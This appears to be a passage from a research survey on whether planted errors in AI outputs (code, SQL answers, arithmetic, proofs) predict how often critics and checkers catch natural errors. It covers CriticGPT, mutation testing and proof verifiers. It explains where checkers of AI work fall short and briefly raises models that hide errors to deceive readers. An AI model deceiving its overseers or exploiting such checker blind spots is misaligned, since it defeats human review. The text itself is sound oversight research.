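McAleese and colleagues compared planted bugs with natural ones. The natural set contained ChatGPT programs that a rater had scored low and identified a clear problem in. Other people then reviewed both sets, and contractors judged whether each review had missed any clear and severe problem. Reviews of the natural set missed such problems less often than reviews of the planted set. Contractors also rated the planted bugs as more severe than the natural ones.

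This comparison favours easy natural bugs, because someone had already found every one of them. Suppose a model makes 300 bugs, and raters have a 90% chance of catching each bug in one third of them, 50% in another third and 10% in the rest. Raters catch half of the bugs on average. The first rater finds 90 + 50 + 10 = 150. If a second rater reviews only those 150, she will find about 81 + 25 + 1 = 107 of them, or 71%. In general, her detection rate will be

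average of p² / average of p

where p is a rater's chance of catching a given bug. A planted set with a detection rate of 50% would look harder than this natural set, even though it is exactly as hard as the model's bugs overall. The result therefore doesn't show that planted bugs are harder than natural bugs in general. The difference in severity is harder to explain this way, since a low score should, if anything, point to a serious bug.

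Critics trained mainly on planted bugs carried some of their skill over to natural ones. On natural bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human reviewers' 63% of the time, and to ChatGPT's equally often. The models' lead over people was larger on planted bugs, where contractors preferred the models' critiques more than 80% of the time.

The ranking of two of the critics was less consistent between planted and natural bugs. A basic version of CriticGPT missed substantially fewer planted bugs than ChatGPT, but its critiques of natural bugs could be less complete than ChatGPT's, perhaps partly because it had learned to leave out types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues also point out that it was more cautious, with fewer false alarms, and had received less training than ChatGPT. Compared with a version of ChatGPT trained on a similar scale,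 CriticGPT missed less and raised fewer false alarms, even on natural bugs. The full version of CriticGPT, which chose the best of 28 candidate critiques, also beat ChatGPT on both sets.

### Planted errors in database answers

In one system that answers questions about databases, automatic checks caught planted errors far more often than natural ones. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) audited a confidence score that their own company had designed. The system uses a language model to write queries in SQL, the standard database language, and summarize the results. The score then determines whether the system shows the answer, shows it with a warning, or withholds it.

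GPT-5.1 answered 1,534 questions from BIRD, a public benchmark. Venkat and Anjali planted 480 errors in answers labelled as correct, 60 of each of eight kinds. If an error changed the query, they ran the new query and had the model rewrite its answer to match the new results. This removed any contradiction between the error and the text that followed it.

| Error | Withheld with the error | Withheld without it |
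|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent table | 100% | 35% |
| Badly matched tables | 100% | 37% |
| Placeholder code treated as a real value | 100% | 40% |
| Wrong number in the text | 100% | 40% |
| Wrong time period | 90% | 42% |
| Wrong calculation, such as a sum instead of an average | 75% | 38% |
| Answer to a different question | 75% | 33% |
| Partial answer | 70% | 33% |

The system uses fixed rules to look for the first four kinds and a language model judge to look for the other four. It withheld 89% of the planted errors overall, but only 43.7% of the wrong answers that GPT-5.1 gave with no planted error.

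Even the 43.7% figure overstates how well the score recognized natural errors, because using the score also withheld 35.7% of the correct answers. Many of those correct answers contained unsupported commentary. In one case, the model wrote that a superpower "appears frequently in the dataset" based on a single count. The score penalized such remarks heavily, although the answers were usually right.

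The unchanged answers allow a fairer comparison. For the four kinds of error that the judge looks for, planting an error raised the share of withheld answers from about 37% to 78%, while natural errors raised it only from 36% to 44%. The score's d′, the previous section's measure of how well a checker separates flawed work from sound work, was about 1.1 for the planted errors and 0.2 for the natural ones.

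Some of the gap could come from wrong labels. GPT-5.4 decided which answers were correct, and when Venkat and Anjali labelled the same answers again with a rebuilt version of the procedure, 114 changed from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong. If the original labels were too strict, some of the "wrong" answers that the system showed were actually right. Two people later checked ten answers to questions from another benchmark and agreed with the model's labels on all ten, but ten is too few to rule out labelling errors.

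A more general reason for the gap is that each planted error changed one part of a correct answer to a question GPT-5.1 had understood. Natural errors are more common on questions that the model has misunderstood. Venkat and Anjali illustrate this with a model that counts the sites in a US state where a certain chemical is stored. The model searches the location column for the state's name and finds 2 sites. It misses most of the 213 sites because the organization stopped filling in that column years ago and now records the state in each site's identification number. The answer still passes every rule, because the table exists, the count is correct for that search, and the text matches the result.

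The planted errors could also have misled the company about which part of its system was most useful. The fixed rules caught every planted error of the kind they check for, which makes them look essential. On natural errors, a simpler method did better. The model answers the question five times, and the system counts how many answers agree with the one shown. On BIRD, a score based only on this agreement withheld 33% of the wrong answers and 6% of the correct ones. On Spider, an easier benchmark, adding the fixed rules and some judge-based checks to the score removed 157 correct answers and only 9 wrong ones from the group shown without a warning, and the system withheld no more wrong answers than before. Venkat and Anjali designed the rules for messier records and note that these benchmarks don't show whether the rules would help more there.

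### Mutants and real faults in software

Software testers face the same question when they use mutants, small code changes made by fixed rules, to judge a set of tests. In the best-known study, *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), Just, Jalali and colleagues collected 357 faults that developers had fixed in five open-source Java programs. They had a faulty and a corrected version of each piece of code, so they could check whether tests that exposed the real fault also detected more mutants.

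For 73% of the faults, they did. Tests that caught more mutants also tended to find more real faults, even after the researchers accounted for how much of the code the tests ran. But for about 17% of the faults, no suitable mutation rule would have helped, often because the programmer had used the wrong algorithm or the fix was to delete code. These faults resemble the conceptual errors that are hard to produce in text with fixed rules.

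In *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (2018), Papadakis, Shin and colleagues questioned how much the correlation means. A larger set of tests will usually find more mutants and more real faults, whether or not the mutants resemble real faults. When they compared sets of the same size, the correlations were weak, although the sets with the highest mutation scores still found significantly more real faults than random sets did. In 2020, Just and several colleagues replied that holding size fixed is the wrong comparison. In practice, testers add tests to kill more mutants, so the extra tests are part of how mutants help.

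Both sides therefore found mutants somewhat useful as a guide to better tests, but this doesn't show that tests catch the same share of real faults as they do of mutants. It is also weak evidence about human raters, because the errors that are hard to catch with tests are often different from those that readers find hard to spot.

### When the errors match but detection does not

In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) took unusual care to make planted errors look like natural ones, but still found a large gap. They wanted to teach small language models to notice and correct their own mistakes in multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles.

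The researchers first studied the mistakes such models make, then wrote software to imitate them. For example, it might change the answer in 9,872 + 86,380 = 96,252 to 106,252, as if the model had carried an extra 1. A fifth of the training solutions contained between one and four planted errors. The sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step followed each error. They trained the models to produce the sentence and the correction, but not the error.

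To check the resemblance, they collected 100 multiplication solutions with natural errors from each model and had the software generate 10,000 candidates for every error. For 95–99% of the errors, at least one candidate matched the model's wrong step exactly. For 70% of the errors by one model, Qwen2.5, the software produced the exact wrong step more than 15% of the time.

The researchers then tested each trained model on solutions that stopped just after an error, and checked whether the next step it generated reported a mistake. The natural errors came from a version of the same model trained only on correct solutions.

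| Model and task | Planted errors recognized | Natural errors recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

Wu and colleagues did not measure the resemblance for Sudoku, so a poor match could explain the drop there, but it can't easily explain the results for multiplication. They explain the results by arguing that natural errors depend on context. The software planted errors at random steps, including steps the model would have got right. Natural errors occur at steps the model tends to get wrong, so it may repeat the mistake when it checks them. Qwen2.5's corrections fit this explanation. It corrected 99% of the planted errors in multiplication but only 40% of the natural ones, and when it failed to correct a natural error, it repeated the original wrong step in a quarter of cases.

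A checker that doesn't share the writer's weaknesses may show a smaller gap. The experiment also used models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, far smaller than the critics in most of the studies described here. But it shows that planted errors can match the types, frequencies and even the exact wording of natural errors and still give the wrong detection rate, because they are in the wrong places.

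### Natural errors with labels

Researchers can avoid this problem by having people mark the errors in unedited model output. ProcessBench and Hard2Verify do this for mathematics. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes both as containing step-by-step solutions in which people have marked the first error. ProcessBench's problems range from grade-school to olympiad level, and Hard2Verify's come from recent competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad.

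One of the ProcessBench solutions simplifies (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44, although the correct result is x + 59. A small model, Qwen3-8B, accepted the step because it repeated the wrong arithmetic instead of redoing the sum. A researcher planting errors would have to guess which sums a model is likely to get wrong, whereas this natural error is one a model has already made.

Two of the datasets in *FindTheFlaws* also contain errors that nobody inserted. In Adversarial MedQA, the errors come from GPT-4's own answers to medical exam questions. By the official key, 255 of the 319 answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues asked clinicians to explain the mistakes, and the clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes per question. In CELS, the errors come from arguments that models wrote and experts reviewed sentence by sentence.

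The CELS errors are only partly natural. Nobody chose where the mistakes would go, but Recchia and colleagues prompted models to argue for both possible answers to each question, so half of the arguments defend a wrong answer. A model told to defend a false conclusion may make different mistakes from one that is trying to answer correctly.

People's labels can also depend on what they expect to find. Partway through the medical work, Recchia and colleagues told the clinicians that GPT-4 had answered only 20% of the questions correctly. The clinician who reviewed every question agreed with the model on 69% of them before this announcement and 58% after. The other clinicians' agreement hardly changed, so the later questions probably didn't cause the drop. When researchers plant an error, their record of the change doesn't depend on the reviewer's suspicions.

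Labelled natural errors also go out of date, because the solutions in a benchmark come from particular models and newer models make different mistakes. Zhou and colleagues cite research showing that checkers trained on older models' solutions do poorly on newer models' solutions. They also say that weaker checkers tend to approve too many solutions by stronger models. A checker's score on last year's natural errors may therefore overstate how well it catches this year's. Planted errors have the same weakness if researchers put them in old outputs.

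Most seriously, a labelled set leaves out errors nobody has found. If three experts read a proof and all miss the same subtle gap, the dataset will record the proof as correct, and a critic that finds the gap will be marked as raising a false alarm. Requiring two experts to agree on each error makes the labels more reliable but removes even more of the subtle errors, because those are the most likely to be found by only one expert.

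Researchers can try to estimate how many errors were missed by comparing two independent raters, using the same arithmetic as in error seeding. In the earlier example with 300 bugs, each rater finds 150, and about 107 of those are found by both. The estimated total is 150 × 150 / 107, or about 210. Together the raters have found 193, so by this estimate they missed only 17 bugs, when they actually missed 107. The estimate is too low because the method assumes that all bugs are equally easy to find. The raters overlap heavily on the easy bugs, which makes their search look more complete than it was.

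### Wrong answers selected from many samples

Researchers can find natural errors without a reader if they have another way to tell which outputs are wrong. McAleese and colleagues tried this with difficult competition programming problems. They had ChatGPT attempt each problem many times, ran the solutions on the problem's tests, and paired one that passed with one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to choose the correct solution without running the code.

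The pairs included bugs that people found very hard to spot, and contractors became less accurate as the problems became harder. Showing them critiques by a language model did not help significantly. In the same research programme, critic models had caught more planted bugs than people did, so the results on planted bugs did little to predict this failure. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the comparison was uneven, because they used a lot of computing power to find the solutions but only one critique per solution. They also used an early critic without the search method that later improved CriticGPT.

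This method can capture bugs that every human reader would miss, as long as the tests expose them. But it works only where tests or reliable answers exist, and buggy code that passes the tests still counts as correct. As with the sneaky solutions to mathematics problems, someone also has to locate each error before researchers can calculate a detection rate.

Sampling also changes which problems and errors appear in the study. Each pair needed at least one correct solution, so the researchers had to leave out problems the model never solved. If they keep only the pairs that people find difficult, the errors are still natural, but hard-to-spot ones are overrepresented. The detection rate on such a set measures how well raters catch the model's most deceptive mistakes, not its ordinary ones.

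| Source of errors | Main advantage | Main loss |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | The error and its place are known | May differ from natural errors in kind or context |
| Errors marked by people | Come from real outputs | Leaves out errors that the reviewers missed |
| Failed solutions from many samples | Can include errors that no reader noticed | Needs tests or known answers, and someone to locate the error |

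None of these sources is a perfect substitute for errors by a model trying to deceive its readers. Recchia and colleagues warn that such a model may make different errors from those in *FindTheFlaws*, whether natural or planted. If deception is the main concern, errors that a skilled person or a trained model has tried to hide may be a better test than a model's honest mistakes.

### Recent results on natural errors in proofs

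Language models now recognize most flawed proofs of competition problems but still miss a substantial share. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested six models on three collections of olympiad proofs written by other language models and graded by people. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs a model accepts and the share of flawed proofs it rejects. Guessing would score 50%. Averaged over three prompts, scores ranged from 76.6% for the small Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

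A prompt that demanded a strict step-by-step check lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by up to 27 points, mainly because the model rejected many correct proofs. In the small planted test described earlier, Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected both flawed proofs. That perfect score on two proofs from a different area of mathematics is consistent with the results on natural errors, but it would have predicted them poorly.

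The three collections grade whole proofs without marking the errors, so the scores don't show whether a model rejected a flawed proof for the right reason. To check this, Naik and colleagues had GPT-5 Mini describe the error in each of 140 flawed proofs, given a correct proof and the grading rules, and read 15 of the descriptions themselves. They then looked for prompts that would help a smaller model find the same errors. The model found 108 of the 140 with the strictest prompt, and nearly all of them across a set of 12 prompts. These are not ordinary detection rates, because the researchers had tuned the prompts on the same proofs and some prompts also led the model to reject many correct ones.

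They also read cases in which models had accepted flawed proofs. Sometimes the model repeated the proof's faulty reasoning, and sometimes it invented a missing argument and gave the proof credit for it. A planted gap might test for the second mistake if it is one a checker would be likely to fill.

Research-level proofs contain errors that are harder to classify. In *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026) examined eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each depended on at least one important claim that the model had not proved. One proof introduced a false claim as "a fundamental result in constructive field theory", and its later steps followed correctly from that claim.

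Banerjee and Bhattacharjee built a tool that looks for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument" and has a language model judge whether the claim needs support. It caught the problem in four of the eight proofs. It missed the proofs that used a real theorem under the wrong conditions without any such phrase. If a researcher had tested the tool by planting unsupported claims that began with "it is well known that", it would probably have scored much better. Eight proofs of three questions are too few to estimate how common either kind of error is, but they show how researchers can build the same assumptions about what errors look like into both the planted errors and the checker.

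### Narrowing the gap

The first improvement is to collect some natural errors before planting new ones. Researchers can sort the natural errors by type and plant each type in the same proportion, or correct the detection rate afterwards, as in the earlier example with negations and wrong numbers. The multiplication results suggest that planted errors should also occur in the same places as natural ones. If a model mostly fails on problems with several conditions, planting errors in its answers to simple problems will give a misleading detection rate.

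Researchers can study a natural error in its original context by comparing the output with a repaired copy. An expert corrects the error, as developers had done with the faults that Just and colleagues studied. Some raters review the original, and others review the corrected version, which serves as a clean control. The researchers then know exactly how the two versions differ, but they still depend on the expert to find the error.

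Researchers can also have the model they are studying, or a closely related one, write the planted errors. McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to do this because the resulting bugs should be closer to the ones models make naturally. Prompting alone may not be enough. Wu and colleagues found in early experiments that language models often pointed out the mistake they were making or wrote an implausible one. A model can also write a wrong step on request when it could have produced the right one, which differs from failing to work out the right one. Researchers can test whether this difference matters by giving the same critic both the planted errors and a sample of the model's natural ones.

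Whatever method they choose, researchers should report detection rates and false alarms separately for planted and natural errors. Venkat and Anjali recommend this for their own system, where a single figure of 89% would have hidden the 43.7%. With 100 independent natural errors, researchers can estimate a detection rate near 50% to within about 10 percentage points. The sample won't include errors nobody has found, but it can show a large gap between the planted and natural detection rates.

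Researchers need several critics, as well as several errors, to check whether planted errors rank critics correctly. With only three critics, two unrelated rankings have a one-in-six chance of being identical. The critics should also work in different ways. If they are all versions of one model, the planted errors may rank them correctly but still fail to predict how they compare with a human reviewer or a set of fixed rules.
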